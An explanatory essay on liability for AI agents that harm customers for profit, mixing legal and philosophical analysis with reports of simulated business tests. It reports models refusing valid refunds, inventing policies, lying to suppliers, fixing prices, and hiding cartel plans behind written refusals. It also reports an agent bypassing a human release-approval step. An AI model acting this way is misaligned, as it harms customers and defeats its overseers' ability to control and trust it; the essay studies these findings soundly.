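# Who is responsible when an AI agent harms customers for profit

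## What does it mean to answer for an AI agent's decision?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps and can take actions such as sending messages, setting prices or moving money. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process refunds, recommend products and run marketing campaigns. Sometimes an agent's actions cost customers money and earn money for the business. Several parties might then have to answer for those actions: the business that used the agent, the companies that made it, the managers who chose its goal and the employees who oversee it. The agent itself cannot, because the law does not treat software as a person.

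Answering for a decision can mean having caused a harm, deserving blame for it, owing someone an explanation, or owing someone money. One person may be responsible in all four senses, or a different person in each.

### How an agent handles a refund

An AI agent usually plans with a large language model, a program that on its own only produces text. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding ways to break a task into smaller ones, a memory outside the model, and tools, which are connections to other software that let the model's output take effect (Kolt, 2026, *Governing AI Agents*).

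When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, for example, the agent already has a goal, written instructions and tools for looking up an order, opening the returns policy, issuing a payment and sending an email. The model receives all of this with the customer's message and produces a next step, such as a request to look up the order. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces another step. This loop repeats until the agent has paid the customer or sent a refusal. Parts of the system can be fixed code, such as a payment cap that applies whatever the model produces, but the model chooses the steps, and the same complaint may lead to different steps on different days.

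Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which website to use, which customers to target or how to market to them, so the agent has to decide. Kolt worries that an agent can do well on profit at the expense of avoiding shady practices, because only profit is easy to measure.

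In March 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, reported in *Agentic AI and consumers* that businesses already used agents to process refunds, but mostly within narrow limits and with frequent handovers to human staff.

### An invented retailer

The following case is invented. Its figures keep the arithmetic simple and do not estimate how often real agents behave this way.

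A retailer buys an agent from a company that built it on top of another company's model. The retailer's managers put the agent in charge of refunds and give it the goal of raising quarterly profit. An employee's job is to supervise it. Each quarter the agent receives 100,000 valid refund requests averaging $40. It pays 80,000 of them and rejects the other 20,000, worth $800,000, by citing a policy that does not exist. Of the customers it refuses, 1,000 (5%) contest the decision and get their money, which costs the retailer $40,000 if their claims are of average size. The other 19,000 give up, and the retailer keeps the $760,000 it owes them each quarter. Nobody at the retailer wrote the false policy or told the agent to refuse valid claims.

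### Errors and strategic decisions

A customer who receives one of those refusals sees a false statement about company policy, but AI systems also produce false statements for reasons unrelated to profit. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a traveller, Jake Moffatt, that he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts. The airline's policy did not allow this. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, told a user that each subscription now covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how a co-founder had to explain publicly that no such limit existed. Neither mistake looks planned, since Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer more than the airline wanted to give and Cursor disowned the restriction.

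A strategic decision is a choice of policy or method that serves a goal. Refusing a fifth of valid claims because refusals raise profit would be one, and researchers have recorded conduct of this kind in tests. ("Decision" here means only that the agent settled on one course of action where others were open. It implies nothing about a mind.)

The wording of a single refusal does not show whether it was an error or part of a strategy. A long run of refusals is better evidence, but it can still mislead. An agent that garbles the returns policy at random should sometimes pay refunds the retailer does not owe, so refusals that always favour the retailer suggest a strategy. But a wrong deadline in the retailer's database would also produce thousands of refusals in the retailer's favour, with no strategy involved. A better test is to change the agent's goal and keep everything else the same. If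 the agent stops citing the false policy once its goal is to settle claims correctly, the profit goal was driving the refusals. If it keeps citing the policy, somebody should check the database for an error.

An agent's mistake and an agent's strategy need different remedies. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a guide for businesses, gives an example in which an agent handling refunds sometimes overlooks the company's extended returns policy. It advises having someone with suitable experience review the agent's exchanges regularly, and refining its prompts and workflows quickly when a problem appears. This suits a mistake but may not be enough to stop a strategy. An agent that can no longer cite one false policy, but still has the goal of raising profit, may find another reason to refuse refunds.

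How much the agent can do by itself also matters. An agent that only makes recommendations drafts a refusal and leaves it for an employee to send. That employee must act before the customer loses anything, and can be asked about it afterward. When an agent can send the refusal and close the case itself, the last human act may have come months earlier, when a manager typed in a goal and switched on the payment tool.

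An approval rule does not by itself put an agent in the first group. What an agent can reach with its tools is a better guide to its power to execute than the written procedure. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than twenty members of the country's legal community to discuss liability for agents, and IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) includes an incident that one of them raised. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's software, but the head of engineering, who was supposed to authorise releases, was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

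### Who controls what

Two kinds of company usually make an agent. The developer trains the underlying model, and the agent builder adds the instructions, tools and limits that turn it into a working agent. The deployer is the business that uses the agent in its own operations, here the retailer. A supervisor is a person assigned to review, approve or stop what the agent does. The agent's actions affect customers and other third parties, such as suppliers who negotiate with it. The IMDA group listed nine actors and what each one controls, and the table adapts that list to these roles.

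| Party | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and method, safety tests, built-in safeguards, permitted uses | What businesses ask of the model, though it can cut off those who reach the model through its own servers |
| Agent builder | Standing instructions, choice of tools, order of steps, points where the agent must wait for approval | How the deployer uses the agent, and the quality of the data the deployer supplies |
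| Deployer | The goal, the agent's permissions, the company policies it works from, the amount of human review, the choice to use an agent for this job at all | Flaws in the model or in the agent's design |
| Supervisor | Approval or rejection of actions at the points set for review | The goal and the design |
| Customer | The facts given in the request, and whether to contest a refusal | Everything in between |
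| Other third parties | Their own dealings with the agent, and whether to seek a remedy | The choices of everyone above |

One company can fill several roles. A retailer that builds its own agent is both the agent builder and the deployer, and a developer that sells finished agents is also an agent builder.

The IMDA group observed that the more a party in this chain knows about how the model is used, the less power it has over the model. The developer can change the model's basic tendencies but knows little about any one shop's refund desk, while the retailer knows its refund desk well but can do little about the model. In the invented case, the profit goal came from the retailer, and the readiness to serve it with a made-up policy came at least partly from the model. Either the agent builder or the retailer could also have added a simple check that any policy the agent cites appears in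 the retailer's rulebook. At least three parties (the developer, the agent builder and the retailer) could therefore have prevented the harm, though no single party caused all of it.

### Cause, blame, explanation and payment

Causing a harm is the least demanding of the four senses of responsibility. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without something the person did. By that test, almost everyone in the table helped cause the 20,000 refusals, including the developer's engineers who trained the model years earlier. The test is therefore more useful for ruling people out than for identifying anyone in particular.

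Blame also normally requires that a person knew, or should have known, what was happening and could have acted otherwise. In the invented example, the retailer's spending on refunds falls by 19% under the agent. A manager who saw that figure and asked no questions could fairly be blamed, but not one who had every reason to trust a forged report. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems fitting but no person meets the conditions for it.

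People can have a duty to explain a decision even if they did nothing wrong. Hong Kong's banking regulator, for example, tells banks' boards and senior managers that they remain accountable for every decision AI makes on the bank's behalf. Solicitors Journal, which cites that rule, warns against confusing this accountability with liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. A regulator may question the board first, and a court may still find that another company owes the money.

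The duty to pay can likewise be separate from blame. An insurer pays for accidents it did not cause. The retailer might have to refund 19,000 customers even if none of its employees did anything wrong, because it was never entitled to keep the money. A supervisor who had ten seconds for each refusal and approved them without real scrutiny might owe her employer an explanation but owe the customers nothing.

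The IMDA group gave three reasons for making someone pay: to hold to account those who broke an obligation or were at fault, to restore victims to their earlier position, and to deter future offenders. It weighed these against the wish not to stifle a new technology.

### Why the customer cannot sue the agent

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2 December 2026) explains that an AI system therefore cannot enter a contract, owe a customer a duty of care or be sued for damages. In the Moffatt case, Air Canada nevertheless argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own words. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees.

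American law starts from a similar position. The word "agent" can confuse here, because in law it means a person who acts for somebody else with that person's consent. Kolt points to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, which classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though only "at present". Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have tried to settle the matter permanently with laws that variously deny AI systems legal personhood or consciousness, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature. In California, AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

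So the claim has to go to a person or company behind the agent. The IMDA group thought this was fairly easy when an agent follows its instructions, because a court can look past the software to whoever gave them. It is harder when an agent departs from its instructions or carries them out in an unexpected way. The hypothetical refund agent is a difficult case because it raised profit, as the retailer asked, but used a method that the retailer never mentioned and would presumably disown.

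### The legal routes to payment

Civil liability lets a victim claim money, and it can arise from a breach of contract or from a tort. IMDA describes a tort as a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, that causes loss or harm.

As a rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. Customers have a contract with the retailer but usually not with the developer or the agent builder. Those companies have their own contracts with the retailer, often on terms that favour the supplier. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes one AI provider's terms, under which the business customer is "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A clause like that can settle which company ultimately bears the cost, but it does not bind the shopper with the cracked kettle, who never signed it.

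Negligence is a common tort that makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her loss. The harm must also be of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen, even if they would not have foreseen exactly how it happened. For example, a retailer that gives an agent a profit goal and control of refunds might not foresee that the agent would invent a policy, but it could reasonably be expected to foresee that customers would not be paid.

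Strict liability does not depend on fault, so taking care is no defence, but the claimant still has to prove some link between the defendant and the harm, such as a defect in the defendant's product. One branch of it began with the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay without proof of negligence. Some members of the IMDA group found the escaping water a useful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, while others were reluctant to class software with dangerous things.

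Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another person committed, as when an employer pays for what an employee did in the course of the job. The wrongdoer must be a person, which an AI agent is not, even when it does work that an employee used to do. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed this problem in July 2026. According to Solicitors Journal, it found the doctrine hard to apply directly to AI systems but accepted that an employer may be liable for harm that a human employee causes by using AI at work. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), as the statement is titled, covers only non-deliberate harm, and it is unclear whether 20,000 profitable refusals would count as deliberate.

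The CMA nevertheless tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. The two positions are compatible because the CMA is describing consumer law, which places duties directly on the business. A customer with a valid claim therefore does not first need to show that the agent, or anyone else, committed a wrong for which the business is liable.

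## Do agents told to maximise profit harm customers?

Many agents told to maximise profit do harm customers in simulated businesses. They have refused valid refunds, made up company policies and agreed prices with competitors, although nobody told them to. Most of the evidence comes from a simulator built by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models by having them run businesses. Models varied widely under the same rules, from one that refunded every customer who asked to one that refunded none.

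### The Harvard study

Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes and doctoral student Harper Jung worked with Andon Labs to put 20 commercially available models in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes the study, a working paper still under peer review.

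Each agent began with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas, and its goal was to maximise profit. It had to find suppliers online, negotiate wholesale prices, set retail prices and deal with complaints. In some experiments an agent worked alone, and in others four agents shared a market and could email one another. The agents received no instructions to break or follow legal or ethical rules.

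Agents refused refunds by telling customers that a defect was normal product variation. They also cited company policies that did not exist, just as the invented retailer's agent does. In the shared markets, they fixed prices. Three of them formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate. It collapsed when one member found another selling below the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war".

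The simulation also charged agents for tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, on top of a $2 daily fee. A long deliberation over a refund therefore cost an agent money even if it refused in the end. Soltes and Jung read the agents' reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. They found that agents that had at first weighed refund requests carefully later dismissed most of them outright, often without reviewing them.

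This danger is separate from the refusals. An agent might be willing to pay a valid claim once it has examined it, but still have a financial reason not to examine it. Real businesses also pay for tokens, though an agent has this incentive only if its deployer counts token costs against the agent's results.

Soltes says the agents' misconduct was a deliberate attempt to raise profit. The traces support this better than the refusals alone would, because a database error could cause a refusal but not a passage explaining that refunds cost too much to consider. Whether a trace can show intent in the legal sense is a separate question. The Gazette describes a "broad pattern" of misconduct but gives no rate for each model, so a comparison of models has to rely on Andon's own tests.

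### Vending-Bench, from forgetful agents to cartels

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) presented the first version of Andon's simulator, also called Vending-Bench, in February 2025. The main problem then was incompetence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant text. Agents this unreliable could hardly keep up a refund strategy for a year.

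The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. Suppliers may overcharge or try to switch the goods, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers may demand a refund at any time. The agent starts with $500, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The agent is told that after a year it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In a variant, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored separately.

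Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, prompted the concern about misconduct. It finished its solo year with about $8,000 on average. Inc., citing Andon's account, reports that during its runs it colluded on prices, exploited a desperate rival, and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. In one exchange it offered a customer $3.50, then reasoned further and kept the money. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that its cartel raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that it steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later.

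Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved in much the same way. Andon compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid no refunds, while GPT-5.5 paid all of them. GPT-5.5 also quoted true prices to its suppliers, and still made more money than Opus 4.7 when the two competed. GPT-5.5 did join some price cartels in those games, but it turned down every invitation in a later set.

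Anthropic's next model was more honest and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception of the earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and after accepting one price-fixing proposal it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. Its honesty does not seem to explain the lower earnings. Opus 4.8 lost money for reasons unrelated to treating customers well: it sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted supplier prices roughly twice as high, and often left its machine nearly empty.

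The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, lied to a supplier about a competing offer and started every cartel in five arena games. In a different set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence at most that Fable 5 is more prone to collude, because if the two models were equally prone, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

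In its reasoning traces from one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed's *Claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes a case in which the model refused in writing to join a cartel while planning in its private reasoning to match the competitors' prices anyway. Yet it would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon's tentative explanation is that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does serious harm.

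### The July 2026 contest and later models

In July Andon put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in charge of neighbouring vending machines on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. The agents were told that their rivals were AIs, but not which models. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first cartel, with a minimum price of $2.15 for a bottle that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, saving customers one cent a bottle. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched Sol's price. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5.

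Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games. It also broke 11 agreements with its competitors, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 abandoned one agreement and didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its machine.

Opus 5 ignored customers' complaints rather than promising refunds and then withholding them, as Opus 4.6 had done. Across the six games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechRepublic also gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in this contest, but Andon's leaderboard lists that figure for the separate solo test.

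Andon Labs tested three newer models in September. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. All three lied to suppliers by that standard. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35. Its existing supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. The new supplier matched the false quote.

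None of the three models joined a cartel. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, a sharp change from Opus 5 two months earlier, but it still refused refunds. A developer can evidently remove one kind of misconduct from a model without removing others. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. GPT-6 Sol kept goods its suppliers had forgotten to charge for and continued to sell stock it had promised to withdraw.

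### Why a profit goal leads to refused refunds

The agent's score in these tests is its bank balance. A refund lowers the score by the amount paid, but the score doesn't include the customer's loss. This is the simplest case of Kolt's concern that profit is easy to measure but decent conduct is not.

A real shop has other reasons to pay refunds, because cheated customers may stay away, write bad reviews or ask their bank to reverse the payment. In Vending-Bench, sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and the day of the week, and Andon's description mentions no penalty for a bad reputation. In the July contest, every complaint to management received the same automated reply, which promised no action, and none followed. In one run, Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning, correctly as far as its score was concerned, that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no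 clear penalty.

The simulator exaggerates an incentive that also exists outside it. At the hypothetical retailer, 5% of wrongly refused customers contest the decision and win, so the business still keeps an average of $38 of the $40 it owes each customer. Some of the other 95% may shop elsewhere afterwards, but most of that loss won't count in the agent's score if it is judged only on this quarter's profit.

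The profit goal cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 had the same goal and paid every refund. A profit goal rewards misconduct, but whether a model engages in it depends on how its developer trained it. In part of that training, the developer gives the model tasks and reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. Andon suspects that some of these tasks rewarded misconduct, and that the models learned to justify it as well as engage in it. This would fit Fable 5's talk of market stabilisation, but Andon is guessing, since it did not observe the training.

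Models also differ in the reasons they give for behaving well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, its reasoning more often mentioned the risk of getting caught. In one run it noticed a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, worked out that the rules did not forbid tacit price coordination, and went ahead with it. An agent that behaves well only to avoid punishment is likely to stop when it finds that nobody enforces the rules, as at a refund desk with little supervision.

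Tests that don't involve vending machines support the same conclusion. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios, set in closed environments modelled on real business systems. Each scenario has two versions. One orders the agent to reach a particular result, and the other only pressures it with a performance target. For example, an agent running a refund desk might be ordered to bring refunds below 5% of sales in the first version, and only reminded that its rating depends on that percentage in the second. If an agent breaks a rule in the second version, it chose that method without being ordered to reach the result.

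The models' rates of breaking ethical, legal or safety constraints ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most were at least 25%. The scenarios deliberately set the target against the rules, so a rate of 25% does not mean that an agent would break the rules in a quarter of its ordinary work. The model at 0.0% shows that an agent can work under a performance target without breaking the rules.

An obvious remedy is to add a prohibition to the goal. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people delegate tasks to humans or to language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced this compliance but usually did not end it. TechRepublic cites a similar result from the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how AI models manage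 other AIs. In that test, a plain instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour.

A retailer that tells its agent to "pay every valid claim" is in a better position than the people in the delegation experiment, who asked for the same dishonesty that the prohibition ruled out. It is unclear how much better. The Harvard agents had no prohibition, so their conduct shows what happens when a deployer states only a goal.

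### From the simulator to a real shop

Many of the models showed signs of recognising that they were in a simulation. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. If that belief caused the misconduct, the tests overstate what the same model would do to real customers. Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that people can generally tell a game from real life, whereas nobody has established that AI models can. His reply is a good reason not to dismiss the results, but it does not show that models would behave the same way in real shops.

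The instructions were also unusually bare. Besides the sentence about the bank balance, Andon's prompt in some tests included an instruction to do whatever it took to maximise that balance, which comes close to inviting misconduct. Few retailers would say that to an employee. Still, Suleyman's instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million is hardly more detailed, and the Harvard agents misbehaved without being told to cut corners.

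The number of runs is also small, often five or six per model, and Andon treats the results more as observations than as a firm basis for ranking models. Soltes and Jung worked with Andon on the same kind of simulated business, so the Harvard study and Vending-Bench are not independent confirmations of the pattern. Li's scenarios are a better check on whether it depends on vending machines.

When Anthropic let an agent run a real shop, the agent was too generous. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions resembled those of Vending-Bench: it was to "generate profits" and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Instead it lost money. Anthropic later recalled that employees had goaded the agent into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. That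 December, a Claude agent running a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock.

Two differences could explain why Claudius gave money away while later agents withheld it. First, Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model from the period when agents in the simulator also failed mainly through incompetence. Second, its customers were real people with time to argue. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven such office machines, whose customers could ask the agents for items and custom orders on Slack, a workplace chat service. A model trained to be helpful may give in to someone who keeps asking, but ignore an email when it can do so without consequences. No experiment has separated the two explanations. If the second is right, an agent could favour persistent customers at the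 expense of those who complain once and give up.

Evidence from a newer agent in a real shop would help to settle this, and Andon has opened such a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000, a corporate credit card, two human employees to manage and premises that cost $7,500 a month. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) suggests that by September the shop was losing money fast and had almost no customers. A shop with so few customers receives few refund requests. Andon also monitors every interaction, so the shop cannot test how an agent treats customers when nobody is watching.

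### What a business can learn from the differences

The table sets each model's average balance in the solo test beside the conduct that Andon recorded in solo runs and in competition.

| Model | Solo balance | Refunds to customers | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Not reported | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Not reported | Lied to suppliers, joined no cartels |
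| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $8.54 in six contest games | Invented supplier quotes, cartels in all six games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Paid none | Invented supplier quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Refused most | Lied to suppliers and rivals, joined no cartels |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $655 in six contest games | Proposed a cartel, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused refunds | Lied to suppliers, rejected cartels |
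| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Paid all | Quoted true prices, joined some cartels |

The highest earner never lied, so a business does not have to accept dishonesty to get a capable agent. It is harder to tell from the solo balances whether paying refunds noticeably reduces profit, because GPT-5.5 paid every claim and finished last. But GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in direct competition, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5. Refunds of about $109 a game are also small compared with balances of several thousand dollars. Skill at buying and pricing stock probably explains far more of the differences in earnings.

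A developer's name is a poor guide to how its agents behave. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol both come from OpenAI, but only Sol lied to suppliers. Sol also earns 93% of Astra's balance and costs $104 a year in fees, against $810 for Astra. A retailer that tests its refund desk with Astra and then switches to Sol to save money would be using an agent whose honesty it had never checked. Upgrading carries the same risk, since Anthropic's models became more honest with Opus 4.8 and then less honest with Fable 5 within two weeks.

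Developers' own safety reports do not remove the need to check how agents behave. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it reported the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and Andon published the results of the contest five days later, according to TechFeed. Both findings can be correct, because a model faces different situations in a standard audit and in a year of competing for money, and it would face another at a refund desk.

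A retailer can find out more by testing the finished agent on the tasks it will handle. For example, the retailer could send it a few hundred valid refund requests under the planned instructions and count the refusals, then repeat the test with a different goal to see whether the agent was refusing to serve its goal or by mistake. Some of the requests should be single emails with no follow-up, because those are the easiest to ignore.

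## Is anyone to blame when no person chose the harm?

Someone is usually to blame, though often for carelessness rather than cheating. The managers of the invented retailer never decided to refuse 20,000 valid claims, but they also did not check how the agent met its profit goal. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they could have foreseen and what they could have done about it. Some philosophers argue that nobody can foresee or control what such machines do well enough to deserve any blame.

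### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer hands over control of a machine by telling the buyer what it does and how to use it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors, so its maker cannot promise to remove them all.

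The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could foresee it and had control over what caused it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control what a learning machine does in a particular case.
3. Therefore nobody deserves blame for the harm that such a machine causes.

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up these machines, and that it would be unjust to blame people for them anyway.

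The model inside a refund agent usually stays the same until the developer releases a new version, so the agent, unlike the lift, has not reprogrammed itself since the retailer bought it. It is still hard to predict, because training gave the model tendencies that nobody wrote down and the profit goal leaves the method open. The argument can still hold despite this difference. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that bureaucracies and companies can produce responsibility gaps without any machine that learns.

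In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion about weapons that choose their own targets. He asks who would be responsible if such a weapon committed a war crime, and rules out each candidate. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people. In any case, a weapon that really chooses can do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer is not to blame either, because the officer did not control the choice. The machine cannot take the blame, because punishment has to make the one punished suffer, and Sparrow doubts that a machine ever will. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

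The same reasoning would clear the developer, the retailer's managers and the refund agent. Its weakest step concerns the officer. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, because the officer accepted that risk. He thinks an autonomous weapon is different because it selects its own target. He compares it to a child soldier, who makes choices the commander does not control but is too young to be blamed for them.

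The comparison seems to count against him. If a commander armed children and they killed civilians, most people would blame the commander, and would blame him more because he couldn't control the children. A manager who gives an unpredictable agent the power to refuse refunds is in a similar but much less serious position.

### Blame, explanation and the wish to punish

Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that it matters if nobody is to blame, even when the customers get their money back. He thinks lawmakers can arrange compensation fairly easily, for example through strict liability or an insurance fund, but that it is harder to find someone who deserves punishment.

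Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit. Experiments suggest that they punish according to how much the culprit deserves it, even when they say they care more about deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. The robots cannot deserve punishment, and their makers often won't either, because they didn't intend the harm and weren't reckless or grossly negligent. People will then want to punish someone but find nobody who deserves it, which Danaher calls the retribution gap. He fears that it will lead people to pick scapegoats or lose trust in a legal system that punishes nobody.

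Kraaijeveld, in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), replies that the wish to punish is an unreliable guide to what is right. When no one is clearly to blame, he thinks people should learn to control that wish, as they might try to control an unconscious prejudice. This may be good advice for a philosopher or a judge, but a retailer facing 19,000 angry customers would still be tempted to name a culprit, probably a junior employee.

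Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe four responsibility gaps, and a gap in blame is only one of them. The table applies all four to the invented case.

| Gap | Who is missing | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody chose the false policy |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to another person | The supervisor cannot tell a customer why the agent refused her claim |
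| Public accountability | An official who can justify the decision to the public | No gap, unless a public body runs the refund desk |
| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | Managers assume that the agent builder has tested for false refusals |

A gap in active responsibility can lead to a gap in culpability. If each manager thinks that testing is somebody else's job, nobody tests, and later everyone can truthfully say that they did not know. But never having thought about a duty is a poor excuse for neglecting it, so the managers' ignorance may itself be a reason to blame them.

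### Is it enough to foresee the kind of harm?

Matthias's second premise is about particular cases, but people do not usually have to foresee a harm in detail to deserve blame for it. A drunk driver is to blame for hitting someone even though he could not have known whom he would hit. Similarly, managers could deserve blame even though none of them could have predicted that the agent would cite a made-up policy to refuse one customer's claim for a cracked kettle.

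Matthias asks for too much when he dismisses general foresight in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts perform close to their best, this is no guarantee against errors, and so it does not help to assign responsibility. Blame requires only that someone ran a risk that a reasonable person would not have run, even if no one could have guaranteed a good result. Statistics can help to show whether a risk was reasonable.

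Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a reply to Matthias by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI systems with bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone involved took all reasonable precautions. Nobody is then to blame, and Simpson and Müller see no moral problem in this, provided that the builders made the risk as low as technology allows and did not impose it unfairly on some people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller assume what is in dispute, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge but not yet for an AI system.

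The objection is stronger for a self-driving car in fog than for a refund desk. If the agent wrongly refused 20 claims out of 100,000 and the retailer had an easy way to correct them, most people would accept those errors in a useful system. The hypothetical agent wrongly refused 20,000. Even without a settled standard of care for AI, its managers could have seen that someone should check the policies it cited against the company's rulebook.

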